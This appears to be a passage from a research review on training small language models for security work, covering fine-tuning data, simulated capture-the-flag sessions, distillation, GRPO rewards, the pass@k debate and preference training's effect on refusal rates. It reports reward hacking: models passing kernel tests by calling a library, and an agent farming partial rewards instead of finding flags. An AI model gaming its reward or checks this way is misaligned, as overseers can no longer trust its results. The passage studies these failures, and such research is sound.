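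To improve them, the team sorted the questions into 105 tasks, and experts worked with a language model to set out the steps a good answer to each task should follow. For a question about defending against a known attack pattern, the answer has to describe the pattern, discuss what might obstruct the attacker, explain which weak point each documented defence addresses, and end with general advice. Software then retrieved up to four supporting documents, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rewrote the old answer to follow the steps.

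The two teams share four tests, although Cisco used a shorter version of CyberMetric. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | CyberPal 2.0 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 61.7 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 75.2 |
| CTIBench, mapping a flaw to its class | 55.8 | 69.2 | 63.3 | 86.0 |
| SecEval | 85.5 | 83.3 | 56.2 | 66.9 |
| CyberMetric | 84.7 | 83.0 | 88.5 | 89.9 |

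CyberPal 2.0 gained more on every row, but the comparison is rough because the teams started from different models and used different prompts. Levi and colleagues also tested both security models on nine benchmarks and report averages of 80.4 for CyberPal 2.0 and 64.7 for Cisco's assistant. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.9 on the same tests without IBM's security fine-tuning, so CyberPal 2.0's gain of 14.4 points over that model is the fairer measure of IBM's method.

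Five of the nine benchmarks come from the IBM group's earlier work, and four of those five cover the same kinds of public catalogue as the training examples. The 8-billion-parameter model gained an average of 16.6 points on the group's own tests and 11.7 on the other four, still a large improvement.

Gains were smaller on tasks less like the training data. The CyberPal 2.0 models improved by 3 to 9 points at identifying the attack technique described in a threat report. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 0.825 to 0.834, on a scale from 0 to 1, at re-rating a flaw's severity for a particular product. It gave fewer exactly correct answers than Qwen3-8B on a test of reasoning about full threat reports (38.6 against 42.9 per cent), though it earned more partial credit. The specialised models' pass rate on checks for secure code was also 6.5 points lower on average than that of the ordinary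 assistants.

Levi and colleagues tested the parts of their method on the 4-billion-parameter model, whose average score started at 65.2. Training on the old short answers raised it to 68.6, rewriting those answers in general-purpose formats raised it to 70.0, and the full method, which uses the experts' formats, raised it to 72.7. Most of that last gain came from one test, mapping a flaw to its class, where the score rose from 61.7 to 81.2 per cent. On the other eight tests, the experts' formats added about half a point on average.

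The old short answers worked better than the full method on questions about particular attack campaigns and malicious programs (79.9 against 68.0 per cent). This is weak evidence that short answers teach facts and long ones teach procedure, because differences of this size can arise between single training runs. When the team had a different model do the rewriting, the score for flaw mapping fell by ten points and the score for questions about campaigns rose by ten, while the average barely changed.

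The starting model mattered more than any of this. With the same examples, Qwen's base model reached 86.0 per cent on flaw mapping, while the finished assistant reached only 65.1 per cent, barely above where it began. Levi and colleagues suspect that heavy earlier fine-tuning makes a model harder to teach. Their experiment was small, but it shows that how useful a set of examples appears can depend on the model being trained.

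Other teams have used fine-tuning examples to reinforce knowledge or teach reasoning. Suryanto and colleagues used language models to turn the documents curated for RedSage into 266,000 dialogues that simulate experts at work. RedSage had already been pretrained on those documents, so the dialogues give it practice in using their content.

Yu and colleagues used distillation to teach reasoning, training their Primus model to reproduce step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model. They report a 15.8 per cent gain on questions in the style of the CISSP, a professional security certificate. They used these questions as a separate test because the solutions were for CTIBench's own tasks. Weerawardhena and colleagues found word-for-word matches in the Primus reasoning data for 83 per cent of CTIBench's flaw-mapping items. When Levi and colleagues gave the Primus models a different set of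 CISSP questions, the version with distilled reasoning scored 73.2 per cent, below the merged version's 78.3. Different questions and prompts may explain the reversal, but the gain doesn't look robust.

### Records of agents at work

An agent has to learn what to do after each command, which a set of questions and answers can't show. Real sessions seem the obvious source of this training data. The CAI Dataset contains 14 months of sessions, collected from users of Alias Robotics' free agent framework unless they opted out. About 36 per cent of the prompts match offensive patterns and 4 per cent are defensive. Only about 0.7 per cent of the web addresses in the logs belong to capture-the-flag and training platforms, so the sessions are much closer to real work than most training data. In 1,059 sessions, people pasted real passwords, keys or other credentials into their prompts.

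The experiments that Mayoral-Vilches cites on such data had mixed results. In one project, Pentest-R1, training the model to imitate about 14,000 recorded steps left its scores on two penetration-testing and challenge benchmarks unchanged, at 3.0 and 7.5 per cent. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation raised the scores to 24.2 and 15.0 per cent. Without the imitation stage, the first score was only 9.1 per cent. Imitation appears to have prepared the model to learn from its own attempts, even though it did not raise the scores by itself.

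Imitating demonstrations can also make an agent dependent on one set of tools. In PIPE, a study covering 16 environments, agents trained on recorded sessions performed much worse after small changes to the interface, while models without that training mostly performed as well as before. Mayoral-Vilches recommends rewriting each record in several command formats so that the model can't depend on one.

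Demonstrations are hard to collect for capture-the-flag challenges because organisers usually shut down the machines after a competition. The contestants' write-ups survive, and Zhuo and colleagues turned these into sessions without running any of the challenges. They collected 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions, leaving out the competitions behind their test sets, and had two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 act out each write-up.

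One copy plays the contestant, which receives the challenge description and the list of files and writes one command at a time. The other plays the terminal. It has the write-up and the hidden string, and it replies to each command with output that a real machine might give. If the contestant gets stuck, the terminal can add a brief hint. The contestant rarely finished without these hints. Software keeps a session only if the contestant recovers the exact string and the format is valid, and a language model checks that the session agrees with the write-up.

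XekRung's developers ran into the same problem of vanished machines and also build challenge sessions from write-ups, according to the *XekRung Technical Report*.

Fine-tuning on the simulated sessions improved every model Zhuo and colleagues tried. The table shows how many challenges the strongest, based on Qwen3-32B, solved on real machines.

| Test set | Challenges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
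| InterCode-CTF, high-school level | 91 | 60 | 75 |
| NYU CTF Bench, university level | 192 | 9 | 26 |
| Cybench, professional level | 40 | 2 | 7 |

Some of this gain may come from practice with the interface, since the simulated sessions follow the format of the framework that the team used for testing. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it, because variety in the training data also mattered. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 60.4 per cent on InterCode-CTF without fine-tuning, 58.2 per cent after training on a tenth of the challenges, and 73.6 per cent after training on all of them. If the model had only needed to learn the format, a tenth of the challenges should have produced nearly all of the gain.

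Simulated sessions can teach the order of an investigation, such as looking at the files before choosing a tool, and what to try after an error message. They are less reliable for anything a computer has to calculate, because a model imitating a terminal writes plausible output without decrypting a message or laying out a program's memory. The model is also given the final string at the start, so a command with a subtle mistake may appear to work, and checking the string won't catch the mistake.

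Hints may cause a related problem. In the finished session, the contestant changes course because of a hint based on the answer. A student model that copies the session learns to make the same move when nothing on the screen justifies it. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that hard challenges need reasoning that unverified sessions don't capture well. Rebuilding the machines instead takes far more effort per session. CTF-Dojo, a later project that did so, has 486 sessions, compared with 9,464 in Cyber-Zero.

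### After the first mistake

During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each step from earlier steps that an expert wrote or a filter accepted. For example, it learns the tenth command of a session after reading nine approved ones. When it works alone, it has written the first nine commands itself. If one of them was wrong, the model may be in a situation that its training examples never covered, where it is more likely to make another error.

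A simple calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability p at each step and never recovers. The expected number of bad steps in a session of T steps is

Σₜ [1 − (1 − p)ᵗ] ≈ pT²/2

where t runs from 1 to T and the approximation holds when pT is small. With a 1 per cent chance of error and 40 steps, the limit in Cyber-Zero, the exact sum is about 7. A model that recovered immediately every time would average pT, or 0.4. Doubling the length of the session doubles the second figure but roughly quadruples the first. Real agents fall somewhere between the two.

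Training on sessions that include failed attempts helps, which is a good reason to hide the write-up from the teacher model that plays the contestant in Cyber-Zero. Without the write-up, the teacher makes real mistakes, but a smaller student will make different ones.

In the second step of XekRung's distillation, the student writes the text itself, so the histories contain its own errors and the teacher corrects it from exactly that point. If q stands for the student's probabilities and p for the teacher's, the loss is

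L = E[ Σₜ D( p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ], with y written by the student

where x is the prompt, E is the average over the student's attempts, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

The choice of D affects which parts of the teacher's distribution a small student model fails to match. Σ p log(p/q) grows when the student gives low probability to any continuation that is likely under the teacher, so a student with limited capacity spreads its probability thinly across many continuations. Swapping p and q penalises the student for giving high probability to continuations that are unlikely under the teacher, which pushes it towards fewer, safer options. XekRung's developers use a formula with two settings that can produce either measure or a compromise between them. They apply it only to the teacher's most probable tokens, so that the student doesn't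 waste capacity on copying noise.

The teacher may correct the student poorly after the student has made mistakes that the teacher would never have made, and the teacher's probabilities don't show whether the task succeeded. The method also needs those probabilities for every token. Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide them in full, so someone copying such a model can normally collect only its text.

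### How far a student can pass its teacher

A student model can score higher than its teacher. Levi and colleagues' models with 8, 14 and 20 billion parameters averaged between 80.3 and 81.8 on the nine security tests, while gpt-oss-120b, which had rewritten their training answers, averaged 74.2. The teacher had the original answer, retrieved documents and an expert's outline in its prompt when it rewrote those answers, but not when it took the tests, so the students in effect learned from a better-informed version of it. On CyberMetric, a broad quiz where such help matters less, the teacher scored higher than all the students.

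DeepSeek-V3 had similar help when it acted out the challenges, and filters then discarded its failed attempts. Zhuo and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter student roughly matches DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. But if DeepSeek-V3 never solved a challenge, even with hints, the student had no session to learn from. The training data are therefore thinnest for the hardest challenges, and going further requires a model that can find solutions it hasn't been shown.

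Distillation nevertheless makes security skill easy to pass from one model to another. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B solved 23.2 per cent of the 323 challenges, slightly more than the 22.0 per cent that Qwen3-32B solved without it. The write-ups are public and the teacher is an open model. Zhuo and colleagues call the spread of advanced security capabilities "not only feasible but imminent", and they acknowledge that their method lowers the barrier for attackers as well as defenders.

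Their own figures support a more modest claim. Their best student model solved 33.4 per cent of the challenges, compared with 37.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the previous October. The student failed 166 of the 192 university-level challenges. The strongest closed models have since moved much further ahead. So far, small open models have learned classification and short procedures much more readily than long tasks they must carry out independently.

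Restricting access to closed models does not fully prevent others from distilling them. Customers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for everyday work generated about 41 per cent of the model calls recorded in the CAI Dataset, so a developer who trains a model on those sessions is training it partly on the output of closed models.

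## Reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check

A model cannot learn by imitation to solve problems its teacher never solved. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires only a program that can score the model's own attempts, so it works without solved examples. Such a program is easy to write for many security tasks.

A recovered flag is the easiest result to check, since comparing two strings takes no judgement. CyberGym's crash check, which runs an input on the program before and after the patch, could serve as a training reward as well as a test. When the model writes a patch, the checker must confirm both that the attack no longer works and that the program still does. Without the second check, a model could earn the reward by deleting the vulnerable feature. A program can also check how a model labels flaws and attack techniques, as in XekRung's training, because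 official catalogues supply the right answers.

A check that is too loose rewards the wrong behaviour. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were supposed to write low-level code for graphics processors but passed the tests by calling a ready-made library instead.

### How the group-relative method works

XekRung's developers, like many others, use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For one prompt x, the model writes N attempts, y₁ to y_N, and the program gives them rewards r₁ to r_N. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

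Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean(r₁, …, r_N)) / (std(r₁, …, r_N) + δ)

Here std is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model attempts a challenge eight times, finds the flag twice, and gets a reward of 1 for each flag and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight attempts succeeded, its advantage would be +2.65, because a success gets more weight when successes are rarer.

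Training then adjusts the parameters θ to lower this loss:

L(θ) = −E[ (1/N) · Σⱼ min( ρⱼ · Aⱼ, clip(ρⱼ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aⱼ ) ]

ρⱼ = p(yⱼ | x; θ) / p(yⱼ | x; θ_old)

The ratio ρⱼ compares the probability of an attempt under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote it, and E is the average over prompts. The loss falls when the update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage or lowers the probability of attempts with a negative one. The clip function limits ρⱼ to a narrow band around 1. Once a good attempt is 1 + ε times as likely as before, raising its probability further does not reduce the loss. This limit keeps any one batch from changing the model too much. The loss in the *XekRung Technical Report* also includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

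Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent runs nineteen sensible commands and then submits the wrong string, training makes all nineteen a little less likely. The method relies on sensible commands appearing more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, and it takes many attempts for that difference to show.

### When no attempt succeeds

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that prompt. (The same happens when all eight succeed.) A model that solves a task with probability p on each try gets at least one success in a group of N with probability

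1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A group of eight attempts has a 7.7 per cent chance of containing a success when the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and an 83 per cent chance when it succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Larger groups help, but they take more compute. At a 1 per cent success rate, a group of 64 contains a success only 47 per cent of the time. This is why XekRung's developers leave out prompts that the model almost never or almost always solves.

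The earlier stages of training therefore determine much of what this stage can improve. Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, trained four small open models to assign labels from security catalogues, and two of their results are close to the numbers above. On a test of naming the attack technique in a described scenario, GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B from 17.4 to 32.0 per cent, but raised the smaller Llama 3.2 3B only from 1.0 to 5.2 per cent. The models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting score, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts.

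Partial credit is one remedy. Minerva's scoring programs give half a point for naming the right attack technique but the wrong variant of it. When the answer is a set, such as the defences that apply to an attack, the reward is

r = 2 · |P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

where P is the model's set and T the correct one. A model that lists three defences, two of them among the four correct ones, earns 0.57. For a flaw's severity, the reward falls by a tenth for each point of error on the ten-point scale. With rewards like these, a group can contain better and worse attempts even when none is fully right.

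GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so partial credit can count as much as full credit. If two of eight attempts earn 0.5 and the rest earn nothing, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, as if those two had been fully correct. This is fine for a half-right answer but causes trouble when the half point goes to something superficial. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025), the model received 1.0 for the correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without error, 0.2 for a valid request to the code tool and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. On hard challenges it almost never found the flag and learned to collect the smaller rewards instead. The researchers ended up training it only on easy challenges.

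Alam and colleagues go further and show the model the answer. When none of the eight attempts at a prompt is fully correct, their software gives the official label to a slowly updated copy of the model and prompts it for a short justification. Filters discard justifications that are wrong, badly reasoned or openly based on the revealed label. The software then fine-tunes the model to produce the remaining justifications and their labels from the original prompt, which doesn't include the answer. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on attack techniques from 5.2 to 21.8 per cent. Increasing the number of attempts did not have this effect. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.0 per cent across all of Minerva's tests with eight attempts per prompt and 53.9 per cent with 12.

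### Finding enough tasks to practise on

Minerva's models each trained for 500 steps on batches of 128 prompts, with eight attempts at each prompt, or about half a million attempts per model. Checking a label takes a fraction of a second, so that many attempts is practical. An agent that attacks a machine needs a fresh copy of that machine for every attempt, with the right software versions, the flaw in place and a way to tell whether the attack worked. XekRung's developers call live practice on capture-the-flag challenges practically infeasible, because the machines rarely remain available after the competition.

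The published experiments get around this shortage in different ways. Muzsai and colleagues chose cryptography because a challenge requires only an encrypted message and somewhere to run Python, not a target machine. Their Random-Crypto software picks one of 50 types of weak encryption, generates random keys, encrypts a random flag and has a language model write a short story around it. The team generated 5,000 training challenges this way and could have generated as many as it wanted. But the set contains far fewer than 5,000 distinct problems, because every challenge is one of the same 50 puzzles with new numbers.

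*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model in two stages, first on recorded work and then on an existing set of live challenges. The first stage uses more than 500 public walkthroughs of practice machines, split into single steps. At each step the model proposes a command and earns a full point if it matches the expert's command, or less if it is only similar. A program can compute this reward, but the reward measures similarity to the expert's command, not whether the proposed command would have worked. The second stage uses InterCode-CTF, a collection of beginners' challenges with working terminals. The model earns 1.0 for finding the flag and 0.1 for each valid command that runs, and loses 0.1 for each command that fails.

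Minerva uses no live machines. Its 32,000 training examples come from public records, which already contain the official answers. The examples cover 16 tasks, such as matching a described flaw to its class or a detection rule to the technique it detects.

Practice environments also have to withstand what the model does in them. In Muzsai and colleagues' experiments, the agent sometimes crashed the container running its code by trying to list every possible six-character string in memory.

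### Gains on the trained tasks

Muzsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for about 250 steps of 32 attempts each, on a single graphics processor. They tried one version with hints in the prompts, one without, and one that began with hints and later dropped them. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model solved at least once in eight tries, except for the second column, which counts tasks it solved at least five times.

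| Training | Random-Crypto | Random-Crypto, five of eight | picoCTF | Cryptography quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | about 7 | about 4 |
| With hints | 90 | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| Without hints | 88 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Hints first, then none | 90 | 14 | 18 | 19 |

The rise from 10 to about 90 per cent probably overstates the gain, because the 10 per cent matches the untrained model's score on all 50 test challenges, while the trained models' scores are for the easy ones. Elsewhere in their paper, Muzsai and colleagues give a starting score of 35 per cent, which may be the untrained model's score on the easy challenges alone. A rise from 35 to 88 per cent is still large for so little training.

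Within the first 50 steps, the model learned to write answers in the required format and produce code that ran. The share of attempts that found the flag rose more slowly, from 10 to 30 per cent over the whole of training.

Kong and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They gave it three tries at each task in two benchmarks that the live stage did not use: AutoPenBench (33 penetration-testing tasks) and Cybench (40 professional-level challenges). They report percentages, but task counts are easier to judge.

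| Version | AutoPenBench, of 33 | Cybench, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| GRPO on the walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
| GRPO on live challenges | 3 | 4 |
| Both GRPO stages | 8 | 6 |

The finished model learned from the walkthroughs through GRPO, and supervised fine-tuning was used only in a comparison run, so the finished model's result doesn't show that plain imitation prepared it for live practice. The two GRPO stages seem to work better together than separately, as one would expect if the first makes successes common enough for the model to learn from them in the second. But on Cybench, the model solved only one more task after the second stage, which could easily be luck.

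GRPO alone added about 11.5 percentage points on average across Minerva's four models and 12 tests, and revealing the answers to hard prompts added another 4.3. These figures may slightly overstate the gains, because Alam and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep partly by its score on 900 examples that also appear in five of the final tests.

### Gains on other tasks

Four of Minerva's twelve tests match tasks in its training data. The scores below are average percentages for the starting model, the model after GRPO, and the model after the full method.

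| Starting model | Trained tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 37.1 → 53.0 → 61.7 | 54.4 → 57.5 → 59.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, assistant | 4.9 → 31.5 → 46.4 | 47.2 → 47.4 → 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, base model | 35.4 → 40.3 → 49.1 | 38.7 → 50.3 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, base model | 33.2 → 43.2 → 42.6 | 24.8 → 49.8 → 50.7 |

Training seems to have carried over well to new tasks for the Qwen models and hardly at all for the Llama models. This is most likely because the Qwen models began as base models and still had to learn to answer questions. GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's score on CyberMetric, a quiz of general security knowledge, from 50.1 to 85.8 per cent. Most of the facts it needed were probably already in the model, since practice at labelling can't have taught it that many. It probably learned to give its answers in a form the scoring program could read.

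For Llama 3.1 8B, most of the gain on other tasks came from one test that closely resembled the training. In that test, the model has to name the attack technique that a detection rule from the security company Elastic is meant to catch, and it had trained on the same task with other companies' rules. GRPO raised its score from 14.4 to 32.2 per cent. The four tests of extracting names and other details from reports did not resemble the training, and scores fell slightly on three of them.

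Random-Crypto's results on other tasks are weaker than they look. Of the 120 picoCTF challenges, 95 come with files the agent could not handle well, and the version that was most consistent on Random-Crypto gained almost nothing. The quiz score rose from 4 to 19 per cent, which is far below random guessing. Each question has four to eight options, and if only one is right, a model guessing at random would pick it at least once in eight tries about two thirds of the time, even with eight options. The rise probably means the model got better at giving a usable answer, since its instructions still told it to submit a flag.

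Pentest-R1 is better evidence that an agent's skill can carry over, because the agent practised live on beginners' challenges and was tested on harder tasks. However, some of the walkthroughs may resemble the test tasks, and Kong and colleagues report no check for overlap.

### The reward selects the skill

Muzsai and colleagues and Alam and colleagues both started from the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. Muzsai and colleagues rewarded the model for finding flags, and it learned to write and run code that breaks weak encryption. The model that Alam and colleagues trained learned to classify vulnerabilities and attacks, because they rewarded correct labels. Neither team ran the other's tests, but Alam and colleagues did try their model on a benchmark of simple exploit writing. The starting model scored 10.9, and after GRPO on labels it scored 0.0. The zero may mean that the model answered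 in the wrong format, and the full method did better than the starting model. Still, training a model to classify flaws clearly doesn't guarantee that it can exploit them.

XekRung's developers describe a more direct way to produce an attacker and a defender, which is to train two models against each other. The attacker earns a reward only when its exploit works in an isolated test environment, and the defender earns one only when its patch blocks the attack and keeps the program working. The developers publish no scores for either model, so it is unknown how much the two models' abilities differ.

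Small choices in the design of a reward matter too. Pentest-R1's penalty for failed commands discourages careless commands, but it may also discourage an agent from trying things that will probably fail, which is how people find many vulnerabilities. Kong and colleagues found that the trained agent used 31 per cent fewer tokens on Cybench than the starting model, which they attribute to more direct reasoning.

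No program can check whether a report is clear, so a developer who wants clear reports needs a person or another model to judge them. Alam and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare the explanations that their Llama 3.1 8B models wrote alongside their labels. It rated the explanations from two versions fine-tuned on worked explanations above those from the version trained with the full method, which also rewarded correct labels. The reward did improve the labels. That version averaged 60.2 per cent on the 12 tests, while the other two averaged 49.7 and 53.7.

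### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If training only makes a model more reliable, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large k stays the same, because the starting model can solve the same problems given enough tries. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the two outcomes formally. Training expands capability if the trained model can solve some problem that the starting model could not solve in any number of tries. It improves efficiency if both models can solve a problem but the trained model solves it more often.

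Most of the evidence that training only improves efficiency comes from mathematics. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which untrained models caught up with trained ones when both had many tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each, the untrained model solved all 29. But it was already right in 23.5 per cent of single tries, so these problems were not far beyond its ability.

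*What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that training can narrow the range of problems a model is able to solve. For a 14-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper's explanation, which is plausible, is that the trained model concentrates on the solutions it produces most often and tries fewer unusual ones. However, the pass@64 figures would fit 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, and a difference of one problem is weak evidence.

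The best evidence on the other side comes from agents. In *KARL* (2026), which trains agents for knowledge tasks, the trained model scored higher with two tries than the starting model did with 16. This is a large improvement, but 16 tries are too few to show that the starting model couldn't solve the problems. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try would fail all 16 tries about 85 per cent of the time.

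Taken literally, the formal definition makes expansion almost impossible. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so it would eventually write any solution if given unlimited tries. It is more useful to ask how many tries a person could realistically run.

Both sides mostly accept that a model can't learn from a problem it never solves in training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about standard training, and argues that a curriculum can take a model further. This might work, for example, for an intrusion with three steps, each of which the model manages 5 per cent of the time. The model completes the whole intrusion about once in 8,000 tries, so a group of eight tries would almost never contain a success. If practice on each step separately raises the rate to 50 per cent, the model completes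 all three in one try out of eight, and it can then practise the whole intrusion. One side would be right to say that the model could already do every step, and the other would be right to say that it can now do something it practically never did before.

A model can also go further with outside help. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, reports researchers' findings that distillation from a stronger teacher raises pass@k because the teacher supplies knowledge the student lacked. Minerva's revealed answers are a mild form of this help. The full method beat plain GRPO in 32 of 48 comparisons with one try per question, and in 39 with the best of eight tries. If the method had only made the model more reliable, its lead should have shrunk with more tries. Alam and colleagues nevertheless claim only that the method makes correct answers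 common enough to find in a limited number of tries.

None of the three security experiments shows whether training gave the model new abilities or made its existing ones more reliable, because none gave the starting model more than eight tries at a task. Some details of Random-Crypto suggest that training made existing abilities more reliable. Before training, the model often wrote code that would have found the flag, then submitted an invented flag without waiting for the code to run. Learning to wait for the output would raise its score without teaching it any cryptography.

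For security, the practical importance of the dispute depends on how many times an attacker can fail without consequences. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can run a model thousands of times and use a sanitizer to detect the crashes. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries may already be useful to that person, even without further training. Against a company's live network, each failed attempt may set off an alarm, so training that makes a model reliable could turn an unusable skill into a dangerous one, even if it teaches the model nothing new.

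## Human feedback and the refusal boundary

Whether a model should write an exploit depends on who is asking, who owns the target and what the person plans to do next. Most of this is missing from the prompt, so a program can't check that decision the way it can check whether the exploit runs. Developers therefore use judgements from people, or from models standing in for them, to teach a model which requests to attempt. In security, this feedback affects what a model agrees to do more than what it is able to do.

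### From comparisons to training

To turn thousands of raters' choices between pairs of answers into a quantity that training can raise, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. Each answer to a prompt x has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

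where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 2 wins 88 per cent of the time.

A separate network, the reward model, learns to estimate these scores by lowering the loss

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ the one the rater rejected. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model puts the chosen answer 2 ahead, and 2.13 if it puts that answer 2 behind. After training, the reward model can score answers that no person has read, and reinforcement learning uses its scores as rewards. The quantity to maximise is

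E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D( p(· | x; θ) ‖ p_ref(· | x) )

Here p_ref is the model as it was before this stage, D measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price, the model would drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. When D is the usual measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best possible solution has a simple form:

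p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Direct preference training skips the reward model. Rearranging the last formula gives r(x, y) = β · log(p*(y | x)/p_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x). The Z term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only the two models' probabilities:

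L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β · log(p(y⁺ | x; θ)/p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(p(y⁻ | x; θ)/p_ref(y⁻ | x)) ) ]

The formula for p* also shows how training changes the refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of exploit request 10 per cent of the time, raters' choices give a refusal a score 2 higher than any attempt, and β is 0.5. The odds of a refusal rise by a factor of exp(2/0.5), about 55, so the model now refuses 86 per cent of the time. But the probabilities of all the attempts shrink in the same proportion, so if 30 per cent of attempts worked before, 30 per cent still work. Real training only approximates the formula, since the same parameters produce both refusals and attempts. Still, the formula explains how a developer can greatly change how often a model complies while leaving its capability roughly the same.

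Raters need a rule for when a refusal is the better answer, or two of them can label the same request in opposite ways. Developers write these rules into policies, which people or models apply. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) names two common techniques for teaching refusals: reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles.

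A policy on security requests is hard to apply because its categories often depend on facts outside the text. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) outlines one. Verified defenders may get help with finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware, reverse engineering compiled programs and testing patches. The safeguards still block help with stealing credentials, hiding on a machine, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. A rater can recognise malware in an answer, but usually can't tell whose system a prompt refers to.

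Preference feedback affects skill when raters prefer some attempts to others. Bug reports are an obvious case, because the clarity of a report and the fairness of its severity rating are matters of judgement. Mayoral-Vilches mentions a small security model, ZySec-7B, whose developers used direct preference training on comparisons from more than 30 areas of security, including compliance standards. But a rater who doesn't reproduce the bug may prefer the more alarming report, which would teach the model to exaggerate.

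OpenAI's tests show that a model's judgement of severity and the quality of its writing can change independently. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained further for security. The security model did better on a test that scores the impact of new findings, the accuracy of their severity ratings and the quality of the write-up. It did worse on another test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. OpenAI doesn't say which stage of training caused either result. Preference training seems to matter less for factual knowledge, since MiST's developers credited their model's gains on security tests to earlier stages.

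### Compliance times skill

With the filters outside the model switched off, only two of the three factors in a test score remain:

observed success = P(the model attempts the task) × P(it succeeds, once it attempts)

Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts but attempts only 2 per cent of requests. Its observed success rate is 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6 per cent. If further preference training leads it to attempt 95 per cent of requests, the observed rate becomes 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5 per cent. This is 47.5 times as high, even though the training taught the model nothing about security.

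The low score is also weak evidence of how skilled the model is. At 2 per cent compliance, even a perfect model would score only 2 per cent. On a test of 1,000 tasks, the hypothetical model would attempt 20 and succeed at about six, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent on the tasks it attempts.

Dividing the observed score by the compliance rate doesn't fully solve the problem, because models don't refuse at random. For example, half the tasks in a test might be easy, with a 50 per cent chance of success, and half hard, with a 10 per cent chance. A model that refuses the hard tasks succeeds in half its attempts. If it is retrained to attempt everything, it succeeds in 30 per cent. It looks less skilled, but only because it now attempts the hard tasks too. A fair comparison uses the tasks that both versions attempted.

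A model may comply with only part of a request. For example, it may decline to write an exploit but offer a script that checks for the vulnerable version. Published tests differ on whether they count this as a refusal.

### OpenAI's more permissive models

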